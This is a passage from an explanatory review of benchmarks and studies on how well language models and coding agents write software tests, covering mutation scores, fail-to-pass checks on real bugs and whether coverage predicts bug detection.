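Coding agents have since made it much easier to get tests that run. A coding agent is a language model that works in a repository over many steps, reading files and running commands. *SWE-Mutation* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses agents both to write the tests and to make the mutants.

Their benchmark has 800 instances, 500 in Python and 300 in nine other languages. Each instance contains a snapshot of a GitHub project with a reported bug, along with the developers' fix and tests. The 2,636 mutants are faulty versions of these fixes. Sun and colleagues produced them in four steps.

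1. They restrict the agent to the files that the developers' fix changed, and show it which code the fail-to-pass tests execute. These are the tests that fail on the buggy version and pass on the repaired one.
2. The agent plants a fault, following one of five strategies based on mistakes that people and models make in practice.
3. The harness checks that the mutant compiles and that at least one fail-to-pass test fails on it. If not, the agent has to revise it.
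4. A model writes ten test suites for the same instance. Sun and colleagues rank the mutants by how many of these suites they survive and discard the easy ones.

One of the example mutants makes a program process a batch when it holds more than 50 items instead of when it reaches 50, so only a test with exactly 50 items reveals the fault. Another removes the check that stops a program from registering the same function twice, so a test has to attempt a second registration to reveal the fault.

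Not all the examples are convincing faults. One strategy changes an error message from "Resource not found" to "The requested item does not exist". A test can kill that mutant only by requiring the exact wording. That is reasonable if other software reads the message, but if only people read it, the requirement is too strict, and a test suite scores lower for leaving the wording open.

Sun and colleagues report two main scores. The verified reproduction rate is the share of instances for which the generated suite fails on the original bug and passes on the developers' fix. The relative detection rate concerns the mutants:

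detection rate = (mutants killed by the new suite but not the old one) / (mutants not killed by the old one)

In one task the agent improves a deficient suite, and the formula gives no credit for mutants that this suite already killed. In the other task the agent writes a suite from scratch, so the detection rate is the mutation score.

Writing test suites from scratch was harder. With a minimal harness that let models work only through shell commands, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote suites that ran on 88.20% of instances, but its verified reproduction rate was only 10.20% and its detection rate was 36.15%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best of the seven models, all from 2025, with a verified reproduction rate of 29.80% and a detection rate of 63.70%.

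A model can thus kill many mutants even when most of its test suites fail verification. This can be legitimate, since a suite may miss the original bug but catch a mutant. But the formula for the detection rate doesn't require a suite to pass on the correct code, so a test that always fails counts as killing every mutant. Some of the kills may therefore be false alarms, and the verified reproduction rate is the safer measure of whether a developer could use the tests.

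To find out how much the type of mutant matters, Sun and colleagues also made mutants with a rule-based tool and with a simpler method in which a model saw a few examples but could not explore the repository. These are the detection rates for suites written from scratch, for five of the models and for the average of all seven:

| Model | Rule-made mutants | Model-made, from examples | Agent-made mutants |
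|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.43% | 69.52% | 63.70% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 72.92% | 52.86% | 36.15% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 55.55% | 35.27% | 25.61% |
| Kimi K2 | 74.12% | 62.43% | 42.59% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 72.16% | 50.18% | 33.33% |
| Average of seven | 71.04% | 55.01% | 39.81% |

(The paper's text gives 85.40% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on rule-made mutants, but only the table's 75.43% fits the reported average.)

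The agent-made mutants separate the models far better, which makes them more useful for a benchmark meant to rank models. Six of the seven models scored within about three points of each other on the rule-made mutants, but their scores spread over 30 points on the agent-made ones.

The fall in the average from 71.04% to 39.81% is weaker evidence that rule-made mutants make the models' tests look better than they are. Sun and colleagues kept the mutants that survived model-written tests, so a lower score was almost guaranteed. They argue that their mutants are also more realistic, and checked this on 25 instances by seeing whether the tests that revealed the original bug also caught the mutants. Those tests caught at least one agent-made mutant for every bug, and at least one rule-made mutant for 38% of bugs. But this comparison favours the agent's mutants, because the agent had studied those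 tests and had to revise any mutant that none of them caught.

Claude Sonnet 4 made the mutants, which might have helped other Claude models. To test this, Sun and colleagues remade the mutants with DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-Coder. No model's detection rate moved by more than 1.5 points, and the ranking barely changed.

### TestSuiteBench: tests written without the code

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, October 2026) requires coding agents to write a complete test suite from a written specification, without seeing any code or running the program. A developer starting a new program is in the same position, with an idea of what it should do but no working version to test against.

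The benchmark covers 165 open-source command-line applications written in Rust, Go, C or C++, including the database SQLite and the search tool ripgrep. The tests run the finished program and check its output, so they are not strictly unit tests. Writing them takes similar skills, however, because the agent still has to choose inputs and state the correct results.

Each application comes with the existing program as its reference implementation, and a reference test suite with a median of 679 tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, wrote the specifications from these tests. Egashira and colleagues then had agents build programs and write test suites from each draft, and sorted the failures into mistakes by the agent and defects in the specification. They corrected the specification and repeated the process until it caused fewer than 5% of the generated tests' failures. The final specifications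 have a median length of 5,635 words, in 23 sections.

Every mutant is meant to break exactly one requirement. For each section of the specification, an algorithm selects up to six reference tests, and an agent alters the program to make one particular test fail. Egashira and colleagues keep the three best mutants per section and have an agent refine them to reduce side effects. They discard a mutant if its intended test doesn't kill it or if more than 20% of the unrelated tests do. The final set has 12,130 mutants, or about 74 per application, and 73% of them fail exactly one reference test.

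The two scores for a test suite are

validity rate = (generated tests that pass on the reference implementation) / (all generated tests)

mutation score = (mutants killed by at least one valid test) / (all mutants)

Suppose an agent writes ten tests. Eight pass on the reference implementation, and those eight kill 20 of 50 mutants. The validity rate is 80% and the mutation score is 40%. The two invalid tests don't count toward the mutation score, even if they fail on all 50 mutants. The harness also runs each suite three times on the reference implementation and removes tests whose results vary. The reference suite kills every mutant, so a perfect mutation score is possible.

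Egashira and colleagues evaluated six agents, and separately asked each to build the program from the same specification:

| Model | Mutation score | Validity rate | Cost per application | Reference tests passed by its own program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | $10.56 | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | $2.18 | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | $1.63 | 86.2% |
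| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | $0.89 | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | $0.14 | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | $0.03 | 65.4% |

Almost all of Claude Opus 5's tests were correct, but they missed nearly half of the planted faults. On TestEval, GPT-4o chose inputs well but often got the expected values wrong. The tasks are too different to compare these results directly, but the first shows that a suite with a high validity rate can still miss many faults. A developer who saw hundreds of passing tests could easily have too much confidence in the program.

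Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents "can build software they cannot verify", because the same agents' programs passed up to 93% of the reference tests. But the two percentages are on very different scales. Most mutants fail only one of several hundred reference tests, so a typical mutant would pass more than 99% of them. A program that passes 92% fails more tests than a typical mutant and may break many requirements. The results show that the agents' tests miss narrow faults, but not whether an agent's tests would catch the mistakes in its own program, which a developer who relies on agents for both code and tests would need to know.

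### Why the agents missed half the faults

An agent might avoid testing difficult cases because it cannot tell what the program should output. To check this explanation, Egashira and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the reference executable as well as the specification, so it could run the program to get the correct output for any input. Its validity rate rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Sol's main obstacle was therefore finding enough cases to test, since it could get the correct output for any case it tried.

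The specification of ast-grep, a tool that searches code by its structure, says that the `run` command accepts several file paths. One mutant searches the first file and ignores the second. Claude Opus 5 wrote a test with two files, which killed the mutant. Sol tested the command only with one file, so all its tests passed on the mutant. Egashira and colleagues often found test suites that, like Sol's, covered the core behaviour but left out combinations of inputs and edge cases.

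Weak assertions also caused some of the misses. In another example, a program should generate a script for the Elvish command shell, but the mutant generates one for Zsh instead. Opus's test requested the Elvish script but checked only that the output was long and mentioned certain commands, which was also true of the Zsh script.

Many of the suites were also small. Sol wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference suites contain, and its mutation score fell noticeably as specifications got longer. Opus wrote only 8.9% fewer but still missed 44.5% of the mutants, so size is only part of the explanation. Zhao and colleagues, who studied other model-written suites, found almost no correlation between the number of tests and the mutation score. The number of tests probably matters more in TestSuiteBench because its mutants are spread evenly over a long specification, and a short suite can't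 reach them all.

Raising Sol's reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased its score from 31.3% to 46.5%, at about five times the cost. Combining suites from different models helped less. Opus, Sol and Gemini together killed 59% of the mutants, compared with 54% for Opus alone, which suggests that the models' tests miss many of the same faults. Opus made its own mutants to check its tests without being told to, but in only 33 of the 165 applications. MutGen's results suggest that agents could gain from doing this more often.

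### Detailed specifications and imperfect references

The specifications in TestSuiteBench are far more detailed than those developers usually write. For 30 applications with extensive official documentation, Egashira and colleagues gave Sol that documentation instead of the detailed specifications. Sol's mutation score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%, its validity rate fell from 86.7% to 75.4%, and it wrote 40% fewer tests.

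This is a large effect, but the 4.0% is not a fair measure of Sol's skill as a tester, because the mutants break requirements taken from the detailed specification, and an agent can't be expected to test a requirement that its documentation never mentions. The result is better evidence that the documentation was not enough to test these programs thoroughly. The main results therefore describe favourable conditions, and an agent working from ordinary project documentation would probably score much lower.

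Egashira and colleagues acknowledge that their mutants need not resemble real faults. A real bug often breaks several things at once, which makes it easier to catch than a mutant designed to fail a single test. Other real bugs arise from interactions that no single requirement describes, and these may be harder to catch. Opus's score of 55.5% therefore doesn't estimate the share of real bugs it would find.

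A mutant that fails only one test can also be unrealistically narrow. In a trial for hostctl, a tool that manages lists of web domains, an agent made a mutant that failed only for the three exact domain names in the reference test, which nobody could be expected to guess from the specification. Egashira and colleagues then told the agents to change the program's logic instead, and the new mutant dropped all but the first of any three domains. They also searched the benchmark for mutants tied to specific inputs and removed them. This makes the low scores more credible, since a sensible test of the requirement should now kill the mutant.

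The benchmark also treats the reference implementation as correct, including its bugs. Early specifications for 20 applications required a crash to report a particular source line, and Egashira and colleagues removed such cases by hand. Less obvious errors may remain. If the original ast-grep had ignored the second file, the reference tests and the specification could have recorded that as the intended behaviour. A test that expected results from both files would then have failed on the reference implementation, and the harness would have discarded it as invalid.

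## Scoring tests by the real bugs they expose

Mutants are easy to make, but researchers have to show that they resemble real faults. Some benchmarks avoid this problem by using bugs that developers have already found and fixed. Each bug comes with a faulty and a fixed version of the program, and a harness can run a generated test on both.

### The fail-to-pass check

The harness first runs the generated test on the buggy version. It then applies the developers' repair and runs the same test again. If the test fails the first time and passes the second, it is a fail-to-pass test and counts as exposing the bug.

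Take the cinema's `ticket_price` function with the mistyped `<=`, which charges a twelve-year-old half price. The repair changes `<=` to `<`. These four assertions produce the four possible outcomes:

| Assertion | Buggy version | Repaired version | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ticket_price(12, 10) == 10` | Fails | Passes | Exposes the bug |
| `ticket_price(8, 10) == 5` | Passes | Passes | Correct, but the bug doesn't affect this age |
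| `ticket_price(12, 10) == 5` | Passes | Fails | Requires the faulty price |
| `ticket_price("12", 10) == 10` | Fails | Fails | Crashes because the age is text |

The assertion with the text "12" shows why the second run is necessary. Any error makes a test fail, so on the buggy version alone, a broken test looks the same as one that has found the bug. *TestExplora* describes a test that GPT-5-mini wrote for a program's calendar settings. The test looked up a setting called "calendars" without checking that it existed, and crashed before reaching the behaviour it was meant to check.

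Models usually write several tests at once, so a benchmark also needs a rule for the whole suite. *SWT-Bench* requires at least one fail-to-pass test and no test that fails on the repaired version. The first two assertions in the table would meet this rule together, but adding either of the others would break it. The rule is strict, but a developer who wants to add the suite to a project needs every test to pass once the bug is fixed.

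The check can still give the wrong result. SWT-Bench dropped 311 of its 2,294 candidate tasks because the developers' own tests did not pass reliably after the repair. In some of them, web requests occasionally returned a server error even though nobody had changed the related code. A generated test that met such an error only when run on the unrepaired code would appear to have found the bug. Conversely, a test that exposes a second, real bug that the repair left in place fails on both versions and gets no credit.

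### SWT-Bench: tests written from bug reports

SWT-Bench gives the model a GitHub issue and the project it concerns. The issues average 318 words, and the projects average more than 1,500 files. The benchmark has 1,983 tasks from 12 Python projects and reuses the data of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models repair the reported bugs. Most of SWT-Bench's published results come from Lite, a subset of 276 tasks.

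Researchers had already tried writing tests from bug reports. *Large Language Models are Few-shot Testers* (2022) introduced LIBRO, a method that generates several tests for each report and ranks them. On Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects, at least one of LIBRO's tests reproduced the bug in 251 cases (33.5%), but LIBRO ranked such a test first in only 149 of them.

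SWT-Bench's main score is the success rate, the share of issues for which the suite meets the rule above. Its second score is change coverage:

change coverage = (changed lines that the new tests execute) / (changed lines that can be executed)

The harness counts removed lines on the buggy version and added lines on the repaired version. A modified line counts once in each, so the cinema repair has two changed lines, the old condition and the new one. A test at age 8 executes both and scores 100%, although it cannot reveal the bug. Change coverage is therefore useful mainly for diagnosing failures, since it shows whether a test reached the changed code.

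These are the 2024 results on Lite, all with GPT-4. Aider and SWE-agent are coding agents designed to write and repair code.

| Method | Issues with a test that fails on the buggy version | Issues with a fail-to-pass test | Success rate | Change coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, standard patch format | 38.8% | 5.8% | 3.6% | 7.6% |
| One prompt, simpler format | 55.4% | 10.1% | 9.4% | 21.5% |
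| LIBRO | 60.1% | 15.2% | 14.1% | 23.8% |
| Aider | 57.6% | 17.0% | 12.7% | 27.8% |
| SWE-agent | 48.2% | 16.7% | 15.9% | 26.5% |
| SWE-agent, told to run its tests | 46.4% | 19.2% | 18.5% | 27.6% |

Tests very often failed for the wrong reason. LIBRO produced a failing test for 60.1% of the issues, but a fail-to-pass test for only a quarter as many. Aider had the highest change coverage but a lower success rate than LIBRO, partly because it often put a good test in the same suite as one that failed on the repaired code.

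Some of the early failures came mostly from formatting. GPT-4 produced a usable file for only 48.6% of issues when it had to write code changes in the standard format, which requires exact line numbers. A more forgiving format raised this to 89.5% and nearly tripled the success rate.

Scores have since risen a great deal. The two highest on the SWT-Bench leaderboard are 89.1%, for Mistral AI's DevstralTestGen, and 52.5%, for IBM's e-Otter++, which uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These scores may not be directly comparable because, according to the leaderboard, some systems write stand-alone scripts without fitting them into the project's test framework. DevstralTestGen appears to be one of these, so e-Otter++ is probably the fairer comparison with the agents of 2024. The two systems' change coverage is almost the same, at 57.6% and 56.4%.

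### Using generated tests to filter repairs

A test that reproduces a bug can also check a proposed repair. In the SWT-Bench experiment, SWE-agent wrote repairs and tests for the same issues, and the researchers kept only the repairs that passed all the generated tests. This filter more than doubled the share of repairs that were correct, to 47.8%, but it also discarded 80% of the correct repairs.

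Suppose an agent proposes 100 repairs and 20 are correct, roughly the rate at the time. A filter with these figures would keep about four of the 20 correct repairs and four of the 80 wrong ones. A developer would have far fewer wrong repairs to read but would lose about 16 correct ones.

That was a reasonable tradeoff in 2024 but would be a poor one today. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% on a different selection of SWE-bench's tasks. If 97 of 100 repairs were correct, a filter that kept only a fifth of the correct ones would discard about 78 good repairs to catch at most three bad ones. Generated tests would have to accept correct repairs much more often to be a useful filter for such a model.

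An agent that can fix a bug can't always write a test that exposes it. SWE-agent solved 50 of the Lite issues as repair tasks and 44 as testing tasks, but only seven as both, about as many as expected by chance.

### TestExplora: looking for a bug nobody has reported

An issue alerts the model to a bug and usually describes what goes wrong. *TestExplora*, from researchers at Microsoft and several universities, tests models without this help. Its 2,389 tasks come from 1,552 pull requests (sets of changes proposed to a project) in 482 repositories. Each pull request fixed a bug and came with a fail-to-pass test. The model gets the buggy code without the issue, the fix or that test.

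The model gets the names of the functions that the developers' test calls, and documentation of what each should do. In the "white box" setting it also gets the code of these functions and the code they depend on, while in the "black box" setting it gets only their signatures (names and arguments) and the documentation. Either way, it has to write a test that fails where the program's behaviour differs from the documentation.

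The list of functions that the model has to test narrows the search for the bug considerably, and a developer auditing a whole project would not have one. In at least half of the tasks, the developers' test calls a repaired function directly, so the faulty function is usually on the list.

The documentation is also better than most developers would have. Few of the functions had adequate docstrings, so the researchers had an agent called DocAgent write most of the documentation from the repaired version of each project. They checked 200 samples by hand and had GPT-5 audit all 1,552 pull requests for leaks. The audit found 16 in which the documentation revealed the repair. But even documentation without leaks describes the correct code, and somebody looking for an unknown bug would not have that code.

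Performance was poor despite these advantages. GPT-5-mini did best of the six models that ran on the full benchmark. It exposed the bug in 7.54% of pull requests in the white box setting and 5.17% in the black box setting. The highest scores come from white box tests by newer models and agents, apparently on a subset of 330 pull requests whose functions had good human-written docstrings:

| System | Bugs exposed | Tests that pass on the repaired version | Coverage of changed lines | Tests per suite |
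|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini in SWE-agent | 9.42% | 82.03% | 47.81% | 13.79 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.79% | 77.68% | 45.66% | 7.69 |
| GPT-5 | 15.15% | 84.88% | 45.59% | 9.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.06% | 87.52% | 47.37% | 23.94 |
| GPT-5-mini in SWE-agent | 17.27% | 93.81% | 47.43% | 23.09 |

Most of the tests were correct but missed the bug. The systems covered nearly the same share of the changed lines, and the one with the highest coverage exposed the fewest bugs, so the differences in bugs exposed must come largely from the tests' inputs and assertions.

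With five attempts at each task, GPT-5-mini in SWE-agent exposed 29.7% of the bugs at least once. This is a generous measure because the harness identifies successful attempts by running their tests on the repaired version. A developer without a repaired version would have to work out which failing tests indicated a real bug.

The paper describes its scoring rule inconsistently. Its formula gives credit for a pull request if at least one test is fail-to-pass, so extra tests could never lower a score. But the text attributes Gemini 2.5 Pro's low score to its large test suites, on the grounds that one incorrect test makes the whole suite fail. That explanation is doubtful in any case, since the two highest-scoring systems in the table wrote the largest suites.

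Another limitation is that each task gives credit only for exposing the bug that the developers fixed. In *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark in which models search whole repositories for bugs, the best of ten models recovered 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed, but a panel of LLM judges confirmed that most of the models' findings were real bugs. The models tended to find local faults such as wrong arithmetic, while maintainers more often fixed incomplete handling of inputs and errors in the functions that outside users call. TestExplora's low scores may therefore underestimate how many real bugs the models' tests expose, and are better evidence of how often those tests expose the bugs that developers chose to fix.

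### Tests that assert the bug

A model given faulty code can write tests that treat the fault as the intended behaviour. Zhao and colleagues give an example from Defects4J in which the same model wrote opposite tests from two versions of one Java method.

The method, `StringUtils.equals`, should report whether two pieces of text contain the same characters. It accepts any of Java's text types, including `String` and `StringBuilder`. The buggy version, which Defects4J lists as Lang-14, compares the `String` "abc" with a `StringBuilder` containing the same text as follows.

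1. It checks whether the two are the same object in memory. They are not, so it continues.
2. It checks whether either is missing. Neither is, so it continues.
3. It returns the result of `cs1.equals(cs2)`, where `cs1` is the `String` and `cs2` the `StringBuilder`. A `String` can equal only another `String`, so the answer is false.

The repaired version uses the comparison in step 3 only if both arguments are of type `String`. Otherwise it compares the characters, and so returns true. Given the repaired version, the model wrote this assertion:

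```java
assertTrue(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));
```

Given the buggy version, it wrote this one:

```java
assertFalse(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));
```

The assertion written from the repaired code is a fail-to-pass test, meaning that it fails on the buggy code and passes once the bug is fixed. The one written from the buggy code passes before the fix and fails after it. Both make the same call, so they have the same coverage.

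The model chose an input that triggers the bug and accurately predicted the buggy version's result, but it treated that result as correct. A careful programmer might have suspected a bug, because a method that accepts several types of text but never finds two different types equal is not very useful. Other bugs, such as the mistyped `<=` in `ticket_price`, leave no such clue.

### How much faulty code affects the tests

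Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, measured this effect with 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. They used 470 short programming problems from HumanEval, MBPP and APPS, each with a description and a correct solution. For the faulty code, they had the models attempt the problems and picked one wrong solution to each, so the faults were real model mistakes.

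Each model wrote tests from five prompts, which combined the description with correct code, faulty code or no code, or gave the code alone. Huang and colleagues then ran the tests on the correct solution to find the validity rate, and on the faulty one to see whether a valid test exposed the fault. These are the averages over the three collections:

| Prompt | Validity rate | Faulty solutions exposed |
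|---|---|---|
| Description and correct code | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Description only | 72.4% | 69.0% |
| Correct code only | 62.3% | 64.1% |
| Description and faulty code | 47.1% | 63.3% |
| Faulty code only | 47.0% | 42.1% |

When the models were given no description, replacing correct code with faulty code reduced the share of faults they exposed from 64.1% to 42.1%. They still exposed many faults from faulty code alone. On short, familiar problems, a model can often guess what a function should do from its name or from the parts that work.

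Tests written from faulty code also passed on that code more often (34.8%) than tests written from correct code did (26.3%). Not all of the passing tests assert faulty behavior, because a valid test also passes if the fault doesn't affect its input. The increase is therefore better evidence that models assert faulty behavior than the 34.8% rate alone, and it was largest for some of the strongest models. On APPS, GPT-4-turbo's rate rose from 29.6% to 55.5%, while Claude 3 Haiku's fell slightly. One plausible explanation is that a model must be good at working out what code returns to assert the exact wrong result that faulty code produces.

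The evidence from real projects is weaker. Huang and colleagues tried 993 bugs from two collections, but the models so rarely wrote a valid test that only 41 bugs were usable. Tests written from correct code detected 13.5% of these on average, and tests written from faulty code detected 7.1%, which the abstract reports as a 47% reduction. These rates count a detection only if every test in the suite is valid. When individual valid tests count, the rates are 35.3% and 31.0%, a reduction of about 12%. Under the strict measure, five of the 11 models showed no change, while GPT-4-turbo fell from 29.3% to 4.9%. The effect is in the same direction as on the short problems, but 41 bugs are too few to establish its size.

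### What documentation adds

On the short problems, adding a description to the faulty code raised the share of faults exposed from 42.1% to 63.3%. This is good evidence that stating the intended behaviour helps a model recognize a fault. The true benefit may be slightly larger, because Llama 3's results with and without the description are identical to the decimal on every measure, which looks like a data error.

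However, the description did not fully cancel the effect of the faulty code. Models exposed more faults (69.0%) when they saw only the description, and their validity rate was 25 points higher. Huang and colleagues therefore advise giving a model only the description if the code may be wrong.

This advice may not carry over to large projects. On the full TestExplora benchmark, five of the six models exposed more bugs when given the buggy code along with the documentation (the white box setting) than when given the documentation without the code. A function in a real project can be hard to call correctly from its signature alone, so the code is useful even when it contains a bug. Most of the models were also newer than those Huang and colleagues tested, and may be better at detecting when code contradicts its documentation. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the white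 box setting also added the code of other functions.

The quality of the documentation also matters. When TestExplora replaced human-written docstrings with DocAgent's documentation, all six models exposed more bugs in the black box setting, with gains of 0.61 to 6.06 percentage points. However, DocAgent had access to the repaired code, so part of the gain may come from details that documentation based on the buggy code would have got wrong or left out.

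### When a benchmark supplies only correct code

Most test-writing benchmarks, including TestEval, give the model code that is presumed correct. They therefore cannot measure whether a model would notice a fault in the code or write a test that requires the faulty behaviour. Adding mutants afterwards doesn't solve this, because the model still wrote its tests from the correct version. Supplying buggy code and computing a mutation score on it doesn't work either because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, this would exclude any test that fails by exposing the existing bug.

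Many studies of model-written oracles don't measure fault detection. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of 83 studies, found that 35 reported it, while 39 reported how accurately the oracles matched a reference. In the `StringUtils.equals` example, a benchmark that supplied only the repaired method would record a valid test with the right expected value. It would not show that the same model would assert the opposite if given the buggy method.

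## Do coverage and mutation scores predict real bug detection?

Collections of real bugs are small and take a lot of work to build, but a tool can compute coverage or a mutation score for almost any program. Many benchmarks therefore use these scores instead of real bugs, which makes sense only if suites with higher scores also catch more bugs. Researchers studied this question for human-written tests long before language models wrote any. Two large studies found that much of the apparent relationship came from the number of tests in a suite.

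### Larger suites score higher on everything

Suppose a project has ten known bugs, and a researcher measures six of its test suites:

| Suite | Tests | Coverage | Bugs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 28% | 2 |
| B | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| C | 10 | 32% | 2 |
| D | 100 | 68% | 7 |
| E | 100 | 70% | 8 |
| F | 100 | 72% | 7 |

A correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no consistent trend. The correlation between coverage and bugs caught is 0.98 across all six suites, but 0 within both the three small suites and the three large ones. Coverage looks like an excellent predictor only because it indicates which suites are large. Suite size is a confounder, meaning it raises both coverage and the number of bugs caught, so the two rise together even if neither affects the other.

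Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, looked for this effect in five large Java programs. They drew 31,000 random suites from the developers' tests, with 1,000 at each size, from 3 tests to as many as 3,000. They measured effectiveness with mutants, so the study involved no real bugs.

When Inozemtseva and Holmes ignored the size of test suites, the Kendall correlation between statement coverage (nearly the same as line coverage) and mutation score was between 0.81 and 0.95. Kendall correlation measures how consistently two scores put suites in the same order. Holding size constant always lowered the correlation, but by very different amounts. For Joda Time, a date-handling library, it fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero. For Apache POI, which reads and writes Microsoft Office files, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and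 0.85. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding untested code but should not be a target.

In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) tested mutation scores against real faults, using 231 Java bugs from Defects4J and 68 bugs in C programs. They drew test suites from large pools of tests written by developers and tests produced by older generators such as EvoSuite. Most correlations between mutation score and bug detection were between 0.35 and 0.75 when suite size varied, but only about 0.05 to 0.20 when suite size was fixed.

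Although the correlation was weak over the whole range of mutation scores, suites with very high scores were better at catching bugs. Papadakis and colleagues compared the top 10% of suites by mutation score with all suites of the same size. Among the bugs for which the difference was statistically significant, the top suites were more likely to catch the bug, by an average of 11 percentage points for Java and 46 for C.

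The same study gives a plausible reason for the weak correlations. For half of the bugs, at least one mutant behaved very much like the bug, failing nearly the same tests. But only about 1% of all mutants resembled the bug even moderately. A mutation score counts every mutant equally, so the few that resemble a particular bug have little influence on the score.

### An objection to fixing the size

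*Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) argues that drawing random test suites of a fixed size is a poor way to determine whether coverage and mutation scores predict real bug detection. Developers write tests to exercise a feature or expose a bug, and the number of tests follows from that.

There is also a statistical problem. A suite either catches a particular bug or doesn't, and a yes-or-no result limits how high a correlation can go. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the maximum is

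r_max = φ(z) / √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of suites that catch the bug, z is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the area above it, and φ(z) is the height of the curve there. The maximum is about 0.80 when half of the suites catch the bug, and 0.58 when 90% do. If nearly every suite catches it, there is hardly any difference left for a score to predict.

This happened often in the data that Papadakis and colleagues used. For the bug Closure-100, 23 of the 6,068 tests reveal the fault. A random suite containing a tenth of the tests catches it 91% of the time, so even a perfect predictor could not reach a correlation of 0.6. Only one test reveals another bug, Lang-51. For that bug, fixing the suite size raised the correlation from 0.39 to between 0.57 and 0.70, although removing a confounder should have lowered it.

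Chen and colleagues make a good case that the 2018 correlations are too low. The complaint about random suites also applies to the 2014 study, but the limit on yes-or-no results doesn't, because that study correlated coverage with a mutation score.

A more realistic comparison on the same 231 Java bugs used suites built by adding a test only if it covered something new. These suites caught more bugs than random suites of the same size. Once no test could add coverage, the best method was to continue with tests that killed new mutants. Both scores are therefore useful for deciding which test to add next, even if they predict poorly how many bugs a randomly assembled suite will catch.

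### Repeating the studies with language models

Neither older study included tests written by language models. Zhao and colleagues did, using 318 Java methods from Defects4J that had each contained a bug. They chose methods that exist in both the buggy and the repaired version, that a test can call from outside the class, and whose bug makes at least one of the developers' tests fail.

The study used 11 models from six companies, all from 2025 or slightly earlier, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Two of the models ran both with and without extended reasoning, which brought the number of settings to 13. In each setting, the model wrote one test suite from the repaired version of each method and another from the buggy version, for a total of 8,268 suites and 101,123 tests. The model received the method and its surrounding code, such as the fields and constructors of its class,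 with a request for unit tests.

A suite detects a bug if it contains at least one fail-to-pass test. This rule is more lenient than SWT-Bench's, because a suite still gets credit even if its other tests fail on the repaired version.

Most of the analysis concerns suites written from the repaired code, so it measures how well they would catch the bug as a regression.

### Comparing models, and comparing one model's suites

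To compare models, Zhao and colleagues averaged each setting's scores over its suites and calculated the share of bugs it detected. That gives 13 data points, one for each setting. They then repeated the calculation with 3, 5 or 10 randomly chosen tests from each suite, to hold size fixed. These are the ordinary (Pearson) correlations with the share of bugs detected:

| Score, averaged over methods | All tests | 3 tests | 5 tests | 10 tests |
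|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 0.617 | 0.205 | 0.528 | 0.589 |
| Branch coverage | 0.861 | 0.679 | 0.855 | 0.858 |
| Modified condition coverage | 0.573 | 0.098 | 0.554 | 0.587 |
| Raw mutation score | 0.863 | 0.702 | 0.695 | 0.833 |
| Normalized mutation score | 0.493 | 0.354 | 0.386 | 0.532 |

Modified condition coverage is stricter than branch coverage. If a discount applies to anyone who is under 12 or a student, branch coverage needs only one person who gets the discount and one who doesn't, while modified condition coverage requires tests for all four combinations of age and student status. The raw mutation score, which is the usual one, counts all the method's mutants. The normalized score counts only mutants in code that the suite executes, so a suite that runs one line and kills that line's only mutant scores 100%.

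Branch coverage and the raw mutation score are strong predictors in this comparison, and they remain so with ten tests per suite. The normalized score is weaker, probably because it gives no credit for reaching more of the code. Statement coverage is a clearly worse predictor here than branch coverage, although Inozemtseva and Holmes found the types of coverage so closely related that they suggested developers might as well use the simplest.

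In the second comparison, Zhao and colleagues analyzed each model separately. They repeatedly drew 100 of the methods at random, together with the suites the model had written for them, and checked whether draws with higher average scores also had more bugs detected. The correlations were typically below 0.2 for coverage, and they were also weak for mutation scores for every model. When the suites of all the models were pooled, the correlations were between those of the two comparisons, at 0.37 to 0.39 for average coverage and 0.48 to 0.51 for average mutation scores.

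Differences in difficulty between methods can explain the contrast. All the models wrote tests for the same methods, so hard bugs lowered every model's detection rate. Within a single model's results, the tests are for different methods. A simple method with full coverage may have a bug that almost no test would reveal, while a complicated one with low coverage may have an obvious bug. This variation can easily hide any benefit from better coverage.

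The weak correlations show that a model's coverage is a poor guide to which methods it has tested well, but not whether a second attempt with higher coverage would catch more bugs. Each setting produced only one suite for each version of a method, so the study never compares two suites by the same model for the same code.

### Why suite size mattered less

Older studies attributed high correlations mainly to suite size. Zhao and colleagues found little sign of this. Between models, the number of tests correlated with the share of bugs detected at only about 0.4, which is not statistically significant with 13 data points. The correlation was weak in the other comparisons.

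They attribute the difference to how the suites were created. The earlier researchers drew tests from a pool for a whole project, so a suite of 300 tests reached many more parts of the program than a suite of 30 because it contained more tests. A language model writes a suite for one method and determines how many tests to include. It may write four tests for a simple method and 15 for a complicated one, so the longer suite isn't necessarily more thorough.

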